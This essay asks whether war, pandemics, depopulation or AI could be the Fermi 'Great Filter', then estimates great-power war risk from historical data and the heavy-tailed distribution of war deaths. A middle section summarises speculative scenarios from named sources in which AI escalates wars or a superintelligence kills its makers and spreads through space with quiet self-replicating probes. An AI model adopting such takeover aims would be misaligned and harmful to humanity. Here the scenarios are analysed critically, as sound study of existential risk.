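Armstrong adds that every year without a nuclear war makes it less likely that such a war is almost inevitable. For nuclear war to stop all but one in a million civilisations within a century, the risk would have to be 13% a year. At that rate, a planet would have had roughly a one in 40,000 chance of getting through the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. This figure overstates the evidence, because nobody would be here to observe the outcome if a war had ended civilisation. But a world that dangerous should also have had smaller nuclear wars, which many people would have survived, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

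### Survivors and second chances

The third condition is especially hard for war to meet. If 10,000 people survived and their numbers grew by only 0.1% a year, the population would return to 8 billion in about 14,000 years. Earth should stay fit for complex life for around a billion years, so even a recovery that took a thousand times longer would leave nearly all of that time. The survivors would have less easily accessible coal and oil, which might delay a second industrial revolution for a long time, but it is much harder to believe that this would prevent one on every planet for hundreds of millions of years.

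If a war killed every human, another intelligent species might evolve from the surviving animals. This is a problem for the view that war is most of the filter. That view implies that the steps before our stage are fairly easy, so intelligence should evolve again. If intelligence is so difficult to evolve that it probably wouldn't return, then a large part of the filter is already behind us.

An evolutionary step that usually takes ten billion years would contribute only about a factor of ten to the Great Filter, yet it would probably not happen again in the billion years that Earth has left. A war could also kill all large animals and set evolution back much further. But a war that kills half of humanity, or even 99%, is nowhere near a filter unless something else stops the survivors from recovering.

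### A few safe planets are enough

Variation between species is an even bigger obstacle to war being a Great Filter. Whether a civilisation fights a ruinous war depends on how many states it has, how they are governed and what they discover first. On some planets, a single government may rule before anyone discovers nuclear fission. Some species may live in one huge colony, or settle a nearby moon early because their own planet has weak gravity.

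Suppose that one civilisation in a thousand is safe for any of these reasons, and that war destroys all the others. War then cuts the number of civilisations by a factor of a thousand, and more destructive weapons cannot increase that factor. For war to cut the number by a factor of a million, at most one civilisation in a million could be safe. Humans are the only technological species we know of, so we don't know how much others vary, but very little variation would be enough to rule out war as the main filter.

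### The best case for war

The argument that war could be a Great Filter starts from physics, which is the same everywhere. A civilisation that can travel between the stars must control enough energy to do terrible damage at home. Sergey Ivliev calculates in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that a 10-kilogram probe moving at a hundredth of the speed of light carries 4.5 × 10^13 joules, equivalent to about 11 kilotons of TNT and a little less than the Hiroshima bomb. At a tenth of the speed of light, the same probe would carry the equivalent of about a megaton. Every civilisation able to expand must therefore pass through a period in which it could wreck its own planet, though having that ability does not mean it will use it.

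The danger also accumulates. A civilisation that survives one crisis will face others, and it keeps the knowledge of how to build the weapons. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, only about one civilisation in 10^22 would survive for 50,000 years, so a modest annual risk could account for the whole filter if civilisations stayed at home for that long. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) argues more broadly that the filter comes from the statistics of surviving in a dangerous universe rather than from any single obstacle. War could then be one contributor among many, alongside plagues, impacts and other disasters.

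But this arithmetic assumes that the risk is the same everywhere. If one civilisation in a thousand faces a risk of only 0.001% a year, about 60% of these safer ones will survive 50,000 years. Nearly all the survivors then come from the safer group, and all the dangers together contribute little more than three powers of ten to the filter. The arithmetic also assumes that nearly every civilisation takes 50,000 years to leave home, far longer than the few centuries Hanson expected.

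A civilisation that rebuilds after a war will probably rebuild its weapons as well, and may destroy itself again. But each recovery also gives it another chance to spread through space. Suppose that each time it rises, it has a 1% chance of spreading through space, a 10% chance of dying out for good, and an 89% chance of collapsing and starting over. Given enough time, one of the first two outcomes will happen, and the chance that it is expansion is 1 in 11. For repeated wars to cut the chance of expansion to about one in a million, permanent destruction would have to be about a million times as likely as expansion in a typical cycle.

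If the wars never kill everyone, only the planet's lifetime limits the number of attempts. A billion years has room for 100,000 cycles of 10,000 years each. A civilisation with a one in a thousand chance of escaping in each cycle would almost certainly escape.

More destructive weapons would strengthen the case considerably, because they could leave no survivors. An engineered organism might kill everyone, or destroy the plants everyone depends on. If such weapons were also cheap enough for a small group to make, a world government would offer much less protection, which would reduce one of the main sources of variation. However, a catastrophe caused by a small group would hardly count as a war between great powers. Weapons that could hunt down survivors on other planets would have to travel through space, find energy and repair themselves for years without help. Such machines would come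 close to being a successor, which would violate the fourth condition.

War could plausibly account for one or two powers of ten of the Great Filter if the most pessimistic views of human conflict are correct and apply to most other species. It is hard to see how it could account for more than about three. That would require a weapon that practically every species discovers and uses before it leaves home, and that leaves nothing behind.

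### Pandemics, ecological collapse and depopulation

An engineered pandemic has one clear advantage over nuclear war as a candidate, because it could keep spreading long after whoever released it was dead. It would also leave no successor. But it would have to reach every remote island, submarine and sealed shelter, and pandemics would have to work equally well on species with quite different bodies and ways of living. A species that lives in scattered groups with little contact might be nearly immune. Pandemics are still probably a better candidate than nuclear war, mainly because, as Armstrong argues, we know so little about how bad the risk could get.

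Ecological collapse is a weaker candidate for a Great Filter. It usually takes decades or centuries, which gives a civilisation time to adapt or to establish itself elsewhere, and at least one group would probably survive. On Earth, the weathering of rock would remove most of the extra carbon dioxide within some hundreds of thousands of years, which is short compared with a billion years.

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes a filter that involves no disaster. He thinks intelligent species stop having enough children, for four reasons that should apply on any planet. A species at the top of its food chain doesn't need many offspring to offset losses to predators. Its technology keeps more of its young alive, and it invents contraception. As its members grow richer, they also find other things to do with their lives.

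A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. The world average fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023. Dougan fits a curve to this decline and extends it until the rate levels off at about 1.35 in the 2200s. In his model, the population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084, falls to 2 billion by 2200, and drops below 10,000, his threshold for extinction, shortly after the year 3000. If the rate fell to 0.6, the figure he gives for Korea, the population would drop below that threshold in 2434.

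Depopulation is a better candidate than war in that it doesn't depend on anyone making a terrible mistake and could affect peaceful and warlike species alike. But Dougan's forecast treats humanity as a single population with one birth rate, when in his own data the rate is 1.4 children per woman in the European Union and 4.4 in sub-Saharan Africa. A community of 100,000 people that grew by 2% a year, and mostly passed its way of life on to its children, would have about three billion members by 2549, when Dougan expects only 10 million people to remain in the whole world. Such groups may well start having smaller families as they grow richer, as most have so far. But for depopulation to be a filter, every such group on nearly every planet would have to do so, and keep it up until its last member died.

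Timing is also a problem, because a slow decline over five hundred or a thousand years leaves plenty of time to send machines to other stars. Dougan replies that machines will never become conscious, and will stop working once nobody is left to use them. He takes the silence as evidence that machines don't become conscious, since conscious machines would have colonised the universe. But a probe doesn't need to be conscious to copy itself, any more than a bacterium does. And the silence is evidence about machines only if there were other civilisations to build them.

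### Garrett's argument about AI

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, expects rival groups within a civilisation to weaponise AI well before it becomes superintelligent. Machines that make military decisions very quickly could then escalate a conflict far beyond what anyone intended, perhaps into a global thermonuclear war that destroys the AI along with its makers. If a civilisation avoids this, it eventually builds a superintelligence that no longer needs biological beings. The superintelligence may come to see them as a nuisance and eliminate them, for example with an engineered virus.

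Settling other planets would offer some protection, since one outpost could survive the failure of another and learn from it. Garrett thinks the settlements will come too late. AI improves mainly through computation and data, and might surpass human intelligence within a few decades. Space travel has to overcome limits on energy and materials, as well as the effects of space on the body, so a self-sustaining settlement may take many decades or centuries. He concludes that technical civilisations typically last only 100 to 200 years.

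He then puts this lifetime into the Drake equation. He takes the astronomical factors together as about 0.1 and adopts an optimistic 0.1 for the biological and technological ones, which gives

N = 0.01 × L.

If civilisations transmit for 100 to 200 years (L in the Drake equation), only one or two should be transmitting in the Galaxy at any time, so it isn't surprising that radio searches have found none.

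This explains the lack of radio signals well enough, but the absence of colonies is much harder to explain. On Garrett's figures, a new civilisation appears in the Galaxy every hundred years, or about 100 million over ten billion years. A single survivor could have filled the Galaxy within a few million years. AI would therefore have to stop practically all 100 million, cutting the number by at least eight powers of ten for our galaxy alone. Garrett notes that biologists often suggest far lower values for the biological factors. With those values, the Galaxy would probably be empty even if AI stopped no civilisations.

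### Where are the machines?

An AI that outlived its makers would not be a Great Filter, even if AI destroyed every civilisation that built it. Katja Grace argued in 2010 that an AI which takes over and spreads is not a filter, and Hanson made the same point in passing, saying that the disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Gregory Lewis (2012) develops the argument in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*. If hostile AIs regularly replaced civilisations like ours, they would be the kind of lasting, expanding presence that we fail to see. We would either observe them in the sky or be dead because they had already reached us.

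Lewis concludes that the more confident we are that the filter lies ahead, the less we should think that AI that expands through space is the main danger, and vice versa. *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* (Armstrong, 2014) argues that if AI could easily colonise the universe, the filter must strike before anyone builds it. Since we may be about to build such an AI, the filter must be behind us unless AI is much harder to build than it looks.

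AI could still be dangerous. Lewis imagines a universe where a planet has a one in 10^100 chance of producing intelligent life, which then has a one in ten chance of handling AI successfully. AI would be by far the greatest danger facing anyone who existed, but the sky would look just as empty if AI were safe, because intelligent life would be so rare.

The objection also affects only half of Garrett's argument, because a war that kills both the makers and their machines leaves no successor. Such a war would have to happen while AI was powerful enough to start or worsen a catastrophic war but still too dependent on people to survive one. That period might be short, and Garrett expects AI to advance very quickly. For war to be the filter, nearly every civilisation would have to destroy itself during that period. Garrett accepts that machine civilisations would be well suited to space travel,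 and reads their absence as further evidence that something stops civilisations early. But their absence is evidence against his second scenario, in which a superintelligence kills its makers and carries on.

### Would a successor expand?

One reply is that an AI might not want to expand. Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested this in 2024, on the grounds that AI might not follow the laws of evolution. By contrast, *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) argues that a sufficiently powerful AI will tend towards extreme expansion unless its designers carefully prevent it, because more resources help it achieve more of whatever it wants. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* calls it paradoxical that an AI aggressive enough to kill its creators would be content to stay at home. That isn't quite right, because a weapon can kill without having ambitions. But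 for AI to be the Great Filter, AIs would have to kill their makers and then stay put almost everywhere.

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov offers a different reason for machines to stay at home in a May 2026 article for the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant. According to Ivliev, Popov argues that civilisations hand more of their largest decisions to AI as they become too complicated for their members to manage. If people want to cross the Galaxy mostly for prestige and romance, a rational AI may see no point in going. Tomaswick (2026), in *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, adds conquest to the motives such an AI would reject.

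This would make AI a filter without any catastrophe, since the civilisation would live on quietly. But rationality doesn't determine anyone's goals. Popov's explanation requires AI to hold back, nearly everywhere and for billions of years, the minorities that Hanson expects to leave home.

Ivliev accepts that AI might abandon empires but thinks it would still want backups. Let V be the value a civilisation places on its own survival and knowledge, p the chance that some disaster in its home system destroys both, and c the cost of sending copies elsewhere. Backups are worthwhile if

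pV > c.

Once machines can build and launch probes by themselves, c becomes tiny. Ivliev imagines launching one probe a year for 10,000 years, enough to send one to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years. They would be small, spend most of their time dormant and avoid disturbing planets with life, so we might never notice them.

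If the AI successors of other civilisations expanded quietly, we might not see them, so AI takeover would remain a possible fate for those civilisations. But civilisations that had dealt successfully with war and AI might also expand quietly, which would explain our not seeing them equally well. The same is true if successors spread at nearly the speed of light, as some of Lewis's readers suggested.

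Ivliev still believes in a filter. He thinks old civilisations with self-sustaining industry in space probably never arose close enough to reach us, since otherwise we should expect to find at least a few of their probes. He estimates that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from such industry. However, the absence of probes is weak evidence so far, because hardly anyone has looked for them. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, agrees that sending self-copying probes is a rational strategy, but warns that natural processes could easily hide traces of their asteroid mining. He suggests looking on the Moon for unusual isotope ratios left by nuclear reactors.

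### If everyone tries to escape

Suppose, despite all this, that a nearly universal filter does lie ahead. Shulman (2012), in *Future filter fatalism*, argues that adopting a strategy to avoid the filter is then strong evidence that the strategy won't work, because other civilisations presumably tried it too. He compares our position to that of a man in an old story who meets Death in Damascus, learns that Death will come for him the next day, and flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him.

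If only one civilisation in a million gets through the Great Filter, and one in ten adopts a safety strategy, then at most one in 100,000 of those that adopt it can survive. For a strategy to give its users even odds, no more than two civilisations in a million could be using it. Treaties, deterrence and emergency hotlines between rival leaders are fairly obvious ideas, so they could hardly make the difference. The same goes for knowing about the Great Filter. To survive, we would need to do something that almost no other civilisation had thought of or been able to do.

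Armstrong is less fatalistic. He asks whether the people who run the world take the Great Filter seriously, or are ever likely to. If that is very unlikely, a civilisation whose leaders did would be unusual, and its precautions might work where others failed. Ideally, we would persuade powerful people and also have evidence that doing so was extremely hard, although success would suggest that it was easier than we had thought.

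Shulman's argument applies only when almost all civilisations fail. If war ends half of them, a common strategy such as arms control could be the reason the other half survive.

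## How often do great powers go to war, and is the risk falling?

Any estimate of how likely a ruinous war on Earth is has to start from history, because we can't infer it from the silence of space. The usual first step is to find a base rate, which here means how often great powers have gone to war in the past. *Great power conflict*, a profile by the researcher Stephen Clare for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts it at about two great-power wars a century over the past 500 years. That is roughly 2% a year, but the figure depends heavily on what counts as a great-power war.

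### Two a century, or thirteen?

Most researchers use a list of great-power wars compiled by the political scientist Jack Levy. *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815* (Levy 1994) counts wars with at least one great power on each side and an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. *Data Analysis 3* (Goldstein) reprints the full list, which runs to 1975 and contains 64 such wars. One began in 1495, and the table sorts the others by the century they began in.

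| Century | Wars between great powers | Without wars against the Ottoman Empire |
|---|---|---|
| 1500s | 26 | 15 |
| 1600s | 17 | 13 |
| 1700s | 10 | 10 |
| 1800s | 5 | 5 |
| 1900–1975 | 5 | 5 |

That is about 13 a century on average. The figure of two a century fits only "general" wars, which draw in most of the great powers. The political scientist Joseph Nye counts ten of those in about four centuries, and Levy (2002), in *War and Peace*, says there have been at least one or two a century since 1500.

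Researchers also disagree about which individual wars to count. Levy's list counts the Thirty Years' War as four wars. It includes five wars from the twentieth century: the two world wars, the Korean War, the foreign intervention in Russia's civil war, and a 1939 border war between Japan and the Soviet Union. Levy's later essay counts only three. *The Long Peace* (Siverson and Ward 2002) counts six. Compared with Levy's list, it leaves out the Russian civil war and adds the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and another border clash in 1938.

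None of these choices removes the downward trend between the 1500s and the 1800s. *Great Power Warfare and the Decline of War Question* (2025) tests Levy's data with modern statistical methods and finds a sustained decline in wars between the great powers of Western Europe, starting well before 1945. Great-power wars have become rarer over five centuries, but it is much harder to say whether the risk fell again after the Second World War.

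### How lucky would we have to be?

Suppose that the risk has stayed at 2% a year, which we can call the constant-risk hypothesis. The chance of getting from 1945 to 2022 without a general war is then

0.98^77 = 0.21.

By 2026 the peace had lasted 81 years, which lowers the chance of so long a peace to 19% if the underlying risk of war had stayed the same. The durable-peace hypothesis, that something about the post-war world made great-power wars much less likely, fits the record better. But events with a one in five chance are common, so the long peace is only moderate evidence for it.

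The peace looks much more surprising if we count every war with a major power on both sides. Siverson and Ward find ten since 1816, or about 5% a year. The last was Korea, where American and Chinese troops fought each other until 1953. At that rate, the chance of going 73 years without another is only about 2%. Siverson and Ward also quote Levy's estimate, based on the past five centuries, that the chance of no great-power war between 1945 and 1989 was 0.5%. The average behind that estimate includes the very warlike 1500s, so it is good evidence that the rate has fallen since then but poor evidence that it fell in 1945.

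Siverson and Ward think the Cold War peace is less remarkable than it seems. They date the Cold War at 42 years and look for equally long stretches of peace between pairs of major powers since 1816. Added up across pairs, the years of peace total 2,660 and contain 881 overlapping 42-year stretches, so they put the chance of such a stretch at about a third. Britain and France, for example, stayed at peace for 125 years despite two arms races and British fears of a French invasion.

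However, the long peace required every pair to stay at peace at the same time, and we can infer little about the chance of that from a one in three chance for a single pair. Their comparison with the years from 1871 to 1913 is more persuasive. There were about 20 pairs of major powers in an average year then, compared with about 12 between 1947 and 2000, so there were more opportunities for war. Each period contained one war that may or may not count as a war between major powers, the Russo-Japanese War in the first and the Korean War in the second. The earlier peace was in this sense more impressive, but it ended with the First World War.

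### Braumoeller and Pinker

The best-known case that war is declining is *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), by the psychologist Steven Pinker. According to the Chicago Council, a foreign-policy think tank, Pinker used centuries of statistics to argue that wars between states, civil wars, genocides and terrorism are all declining, and he credited democracy, trade and a growing belief that war is illegitimate.

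The political scientist Bear Braumoeller responded to Pinker in *Only the Dead* (2019). He told 80,000 Hours that he had wanted Pinker to be right, but found no formal tests in Pinker's book that could separate a trend from noise. He also traced one of Pinker's graphs to an unpublished conference paper, where it was the only one of six graphs that showed war declining.

Braumoeller used data from the Correlates of War project, which records wars and lesser armed disputes between states since 1816. To measure how readily states fight, he counted disputes in which both sides used force, since these can plausibly escalate. He then divided this count by the number of pairs of states that might realistically fight, giving more weight to pairs that are close together or include a major power. Without such an adjustment, the number of disputes would rise simply because there are more countries.

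Braumoeller then ran a change-point analysis to find years when the typical level of a series shifted by more than chance would explain. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any other period since 1816 except the world wars. The rate dropped when the Cold War ended, but only to about the level of the late 1800s. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) quotes Braumoeller calling this drop "about the only good news". He also found no lasting decline in how deadly wars are.

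These results are good evidence against the view that states have steadily become less willing to fight. They are weaker evidence about great-power war, because border skirmishes between minor states make up much of the data, and great-power wars are so rare that their disappearance might hardly affect the total.

### How long must the peace last?

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset asks how many more years of peace it would take to show that the pattern of war had changed. He uses the 95 interstate wars that the Correlates of War project lists for 1823 to 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the timing is consistent with a constant yearly chance of a new war.

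Clauset called a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the top quarter of the list. Before 1940 a large war began every 6.2 years on average, and from 1940 to 2003 one began every 12.8 years. To see whether luck could explain the difference, Clauset simulated alternative histories. He kept the date of every war but gave each a size drawn at random from the whole record, so a war was as likely to be large after 1945 as before. About 62% of these histories still contained a 64-year stretch with as few large wars as the long peace.

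Clauset then extended the simulations into the future. If large wars kept occurring at the slower post-war rate, the peace would have to last about another hundred years after 2003 before it became statistically distinguishable from luck. When he first published the analysis in 2018, he put the figure at 100 to 140 years. Even with no large wars after 2003, the required time would be only a few decades shorter.

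This result doesn't rule out a change in the risk, because the data are so limited. The rate of large wars halved, and the test still couldn't distinguish that drop from chance. Clauset accepts that a real change may have occurred, as long as it wasn't dramatic. He also suggests that peace among European powers may have coincided with more war in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, leaving the world total about the same. If so, the risk of great-power war could have fallen a lot without affecting his results.

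The yearly chance of war may not be constant. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* finds that the gaps between interstate conflicts from 1816 to 2014 follow a power law, with many short gaps and a few extremely long ones. In that pattern, the chance of a new conflict falls the longer peace lasts and jumps after a conflict occurs. A long peace would then be less surprising and more reassuring than if the chance were constant. But the study covers interstate conflicts in general, and its pattern may not hold for great-power wars, of which there have been only a handful.

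### Better data on the 1800s

Both Braumoeller and Clauset rely on the Correlates of War dataset, which makes the past look more peaceful than it was and so hides any decline in war. *The Decline of Conventional War* (Spagat 2023) points out that for the 1800s and early 1900s, the dataset includes only wars between states that Britain or France recognised. That rule leaves 23 states in 1816, nearly all of them European, while a looser definition would give about 135. The data also begin just after the Napoleonic Wars, when Europe was unusually calm.

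The economist Michael Spagat and two colleagues instead used Project Mars, a newer dataset that covers conventional wars worldwide from 1800 to 2011. The 1800s have the highest rate of new wars of any period in Project Mars, but the lowest in the Correlates of War. The share of the world's population killed in action was more than twice as high in the 1800s as after 1950.

Spagat then used the rate of wars before 1950 to predict how many would follow. Whatever minimum size he set for counting a war, there were fewer than predicted. The shortfall was statistically significant for all wars combined, but not once the minimum rose a little above the median war, which killed between 4,200 and 7,300 combatants. There are too few wars above that size for a firm answer.

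Spagat gets stronger results when he measures deaths against world population, but Clauset objects, with good reason, that this method assumes a war in Yemen should become more violent if Canada's population doubles. Because world population has grown so much, dividing by it makes almost anything appear to decline. Spagat's results in absolute numbers avoid this problem. They are good evidence that ordinary wars have become less common, but they leave us about as uncertain as before about the largest wars.

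Several other analyses also find a change around 1950, the year the Korean War began. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) finds shifts near 1910 and 1950, with others in the 1830s and around 1994. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) combines battle deaths with how often books use the word "anti-war", and its best estimate for a change in the size of wars is 1950. These studies share much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Is War in Decline* (2025), a review of the debate, concludes that great-power wars have declined since 1945 but that war in general may not have.

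### Why did the Cold War stay cold?

If the risk did fall after 1945, any explanation has to apply to the United States and the Soviet Union, since they were the most likely to fight a third world war.

Democracy has the best record as a general cause of peace, because democracies have almost never fought each other. The share of countries that are democracies rose from under 10% in 1945 to about half. Democracy helps explain why France and Germany no longer fight, but it can't explain peace with the Soviet Union, and it gives little reason to expect peace with China and Russia today.

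Trade raises the economic cost of war to both sides. The political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal estimated in 2003 that moving a pair of countries from the 10th to the 90th percentile of economic interdependence cuts the risk of a fatal dispute by 32%. They thought growing trade had lowered the risk between the United States and China by 27%. If we apply the 32% cut to a yearly risk of 2%, the risk drops to 1.36% and the chance of 77 peaceful years rises from 21% to 35%. That reduction is too small to make lasting peace likely if the yearly risk stays constant. It also hardly applies to the Cold War rivals, who traded little with each other, and world trade was at a record high just before the First World War.

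Russett and Oneal find that shared membership of international institutions also makes war less likely, though by less than trade or democracy. The United States and the Soviet Union both sat on the United Nations Security Council, which gave them a place to talk. But each could veto its decisions, so the Council could not have forced either to keep the peace.

Nuclear deterrence is the strongest candidate explanation for this pair. Each side could expect a war to destroy much of its own country, whatever it hoped to gain. Studies of nuclear-armed rivals find that they seldom go to war, although they have about as many crises and minor clashes as one would expect without nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan fought a small war in 1999, when both had nuclear weapons, so deterrence does not reduce the risk to zero.

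Nuclear weapons can't be the whole explanation for peace among great powers, because Western Europe's great-power wars were becoming rarer long before 1945. Siverson and Ward also note that the Americans and Russians had never fought a war before they had nuclear weapons. Levy's list does include one, because American troops fought in Russia's civil war, but that intervention was small. If two countries have hardly ever fought, another four decades without a war between them needs less explaining.

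Luck also helped the superpowers avoid war. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American spy plane returning from the Arctic strayed into Soviet airspace because the northern lights had hidden the stars its pilot was using to navigate. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear weapons took off to protect it. The pilot found his way out before the fighters met. Episodes like this suggest that the risk of war during the Cold War was well above zero, though it is hard to know how many of them would have led to war with worse luck.

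Braumoeller preferred an explanation based on international orders, which are groups of states that accept common rules under the leadership of one or more major powers. These orders tend to keep the peace among their members but make war between rival orders more likely. This explains the peace within the Western and Soviet blocs and the tension between them, but not why that tension never led to war. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow argues that great powers have fought mostly for standing, and that they can no longer gain it through war. This could explain why the superpowers never fought each other, although Russia's invasion of Ukraine suggests that not every leader agrees.

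Deterrence was therefore probably the main reason the superpowers avoided war with each other, though restraint that both sides learned in Korea also helped. Deterrence lowers the chance of war by making war more terrible, so its failure would be worse than the failure of the other proposed causes of peace.

### Mixing the two hypotheses

The evidence doesn't settle whether the risk has fallen, so Clare starts with a 65% probability that it has stayed constant and 35% that the peace is durable. These starting probabilities are meant to reflect the general arguments but not how long the peace has lasted. He leans towards constant risk because states still compete without a world government.

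Under constant risk, the chance of a war is 2% a year. Clare assumes that durable peace cuts this by 80%, to 0.4% a year. The chance of 77 years without a great-power war is then 21% under constant risk and 73% under durable peace. Multiplying each starting weight by the matching chance gives

constant risk: 0.65 × 0.21 = 0.137
durable peace: 0.35 × 0.73 = 0.257

These add up to 0.394. Constant risk makes up 35% of the total and durable peace 65%, so the long peace has reversed the starting weights.

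Over the next 77 years, the chance of at least one great-power war is 79% under constant risk and 27% under durable peace. The combined forecast is

0.35 × 0.79 + 0.65 × 0.27 = 0.45.

Clare wrote in 2022 or soon after, so the 45% chance of war covers the period to about 2100. Adjusting for the peace up to 2026 and the shorter time left lowers it only to 43%. He also tried other starting weights.

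| Starting weight on constant risk | Weight after 77 years of peace | Chance of war in the next 77 years |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 53% | 55% |
| 65% | 35% | 45% |
| 40% | 16% | 35% |

The forecast changes surprisingly little, partly because even in the durable peace, an annual risk of 0.4% adds up to a more than one-in-four chance of war over 77 years.

The assumption that durable peace means an 80% cut in risk matters more than the starting weights. If we keep Clare's weights of 65% and 35% but assume that durable peace only halves the risk, the forecast rises to 65%. If it cuts the risk by 95%, the forecast falls to 29%. We can't tell from the record of past wars which cut is right, because even with a risk of 2% a year, there might have been no great-power wars since 1945.

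The forecast also depends on what counts as a great-power war. Clare's 2% is the rate for general wars, but many people would also count a war between only the United States and China. Suppose we instead use 5% a year, the rate since 1816 for any war with a major power on each side, and count the peace from 1953. The probability that the risk has stayed constant then falls to about 8%, because 73 years of peace would be very unlikely at that rate. But the probability of a war by 2100 rises to 56%, because even if the risk has fallen by 80%, there would still be a war every hundred years on average. On these assumptions, the risk has very probably fallen, but a great-power war by 2100 is still more likely than not.

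An estimate of around 45% seems reasonable for the chance of a war with great powers on both sides, but anything from 25% to 65% is defensible. Most such wars would kill far less than a tenth of humanity.

### Washington, Beijing, Moscow and Delhi

Under any given hypothesis, Clare's model treats every year as equally dangerous, so it ignores the current state of relations between the great powers. In 2026 those relations are poor. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) says in its 2026 yearbook that Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 divided Europe between East and West again. The post-Cold War attempt to bring Russia into a common security system has failed. SIPRI also describes China as a peer competitor of the United States, in what it calls a new era of great-power competition.

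The war in Ukraine has killed or wounded an estimated one million people and brought US-Russian relations to their worst point since the Cold War. The war is not a great-power war by Levy's definition, because Americans and Russians are not fighting each other directly. The United States and China compete over trade, influence and AI, and disagree about Taiwan, which is the most obvious place for a war between them to start. Chinese and Indian soldiers killed one another on their disputed border in 2020. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and neither let the fighting grow into a war.

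Great powers could also fight on opposite sides of someone else's war, as the United States and China did in Korea. The Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026 Report* (2026) finds that the number of civil wars with foreign involvement has risen by more than 175% since 2010. In 2008, 59 countries had taken part in at least one conflict abroad in the previous five years, compared with 103 now. Most of these countries are not great powers and many sent few troops, so the increase suggests more opportunities for a clash but doesn't measure how likely one is.

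Some of the proposed causes of peace are also losing strength. Trade between the United States and China has become a source of dispute, and Braumoeller already saw the Western order weakening in 2019. Nuclear deterrence, which was probably the most important cause of peace between the superpowers, still holds.

In the later profile, Clare puts the chance of a great-power war in roughly the next 30 years at about one in three. His earlier mixture would give about 23% for a period of that length. The increase seems a fair allowance for present tensions, but it is a judgement, and we can't determine from past wars whether it is the right size.

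## How many people could the next great-power war kill?

80,000 Hours thinks the next great-power war would probably cause fewer than a million casualties, but it could kill billions. The typical war and the worst one differ so much that no single "expected" death toll is very useful.

The 95 wars between states in the Correlates of War data have a median of about 8,000 battle deaths and a mean of 334,000. The Second World War accounts for almost 17 million battle deaths, more than half the total. Without it, the mean would drop to about 160,000, while the median would hardly move. Statisticians call this a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large events account for most of the total.

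Battle deaths leave out civilians. With civilians included, the Second World War killed about 66 million people, or 3% of humanity. Genghis Khan's conquests probably killed about 9.5% of the people then alive, over two decades. The deadliest case in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) is China's Three Kingdoms period, at 19%, but that period covers most of a century and the figures are poor. Cirillo and Taleb warn that the usual toll of 13 million for a later Chinese rebellion could be ten times too high, because the drop in the tax census may reflect a shortage of tax collectors rather than a loss of population. So there is no clear case of a war that killed a tenth of humanity within a few years.

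Some smaller wars, however, have been more intense than either world war. In the Paraguayan War of 1864–70, 30 soldiers died for every 1,000 citizens of the countries involved, and Paraguay may have lost half of its men. At the same rate, a war between the United States and China would kill about 50 million soldiers.

### How a small war becomes a huge one

The sizes of wars roughly follow a power law, in which every tenfold increase in size makes a war rarer by the same factor. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the chance that a war kills at least x soldiers is proportional to

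x^(−0.53),

so wars ten times as large are about 3.4 times as rare. On this curve, roughly one war in 115 should be as large as the Second World War. One such war in a list of 95 is about what we should expect.

Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, looked for the process behind this pattern in yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. They found that large wars usually became large by escalating, rather than by starting with intense fighting or lasting unusually long. In each further year of a conflict, yearly deaths had about a 10% chance of roughly doubling and a 1% chance of rising at least tenfold. Decreases of the same size were about as likely. Two tenfold increases would take a war from 5,000 soldiers killed in its first year to 500,000 a year.

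Civil wars seem to become less intense once they kill more than about 500 people a year. Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in wars between states, perhaps because states can tax, conscript and call on allies. But they had only 18 interstate conflicts that lasted more than a year. To reproduce the historical sizes of interstate wars, they also had to multiply the first-year deaths of civil wars by 20 and let the fighting change twice a year. There is good evidence that wars can escalate, but only thin evidence that nothing slows a very large war between states.

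Braumoeller thought leaders drift into such wars because they hate losing. Each decision to send more troops looks reasonable at the time, and perhaps reversible. He told the Mershon Center that any war that passes 1,000 battle deaths has about a 2% chance of becoming as devastating to the combatants as the First World War. He put the chance that it becomes more intense than any international war of the past two centuries at about 1%. At that rate, the chance that at least one war in fifty becomes that intense is almost 40%.

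### An average that never settles

A power law with a tail this heavy has no finite mean. The average death toll doesn't settle as we add more wars to the data, because it jumps with each new largest war. Taken literally, the curve also implies some chance of a war that kills more people than exist.

Cirillo and Taleb found a way to deal with both problems. They collected 565 conflicts since the first century AD that killed more than 3,000 people, civilians included, and scaled each death toll to the world population of 2015. They then replaced each scaled toll Y with

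Z = L − H log((H − Y)/(H − L)),

where H is the world population of 7.2 billion and L is the smallest toll under study. For a war that kills 1% of humanity, Z and Y are almost the same. A war that kills half of humanity gets a Z of about 0.7 times the world population, one that kills 99% gets about 4.6 times, and one that kills everybody gets infinity. Since Z has no upper limit, Cirillo and Taleb could fit a power-law tail to it and then convert the result back into deaths. No war on the converted curve can kill more people than there are.

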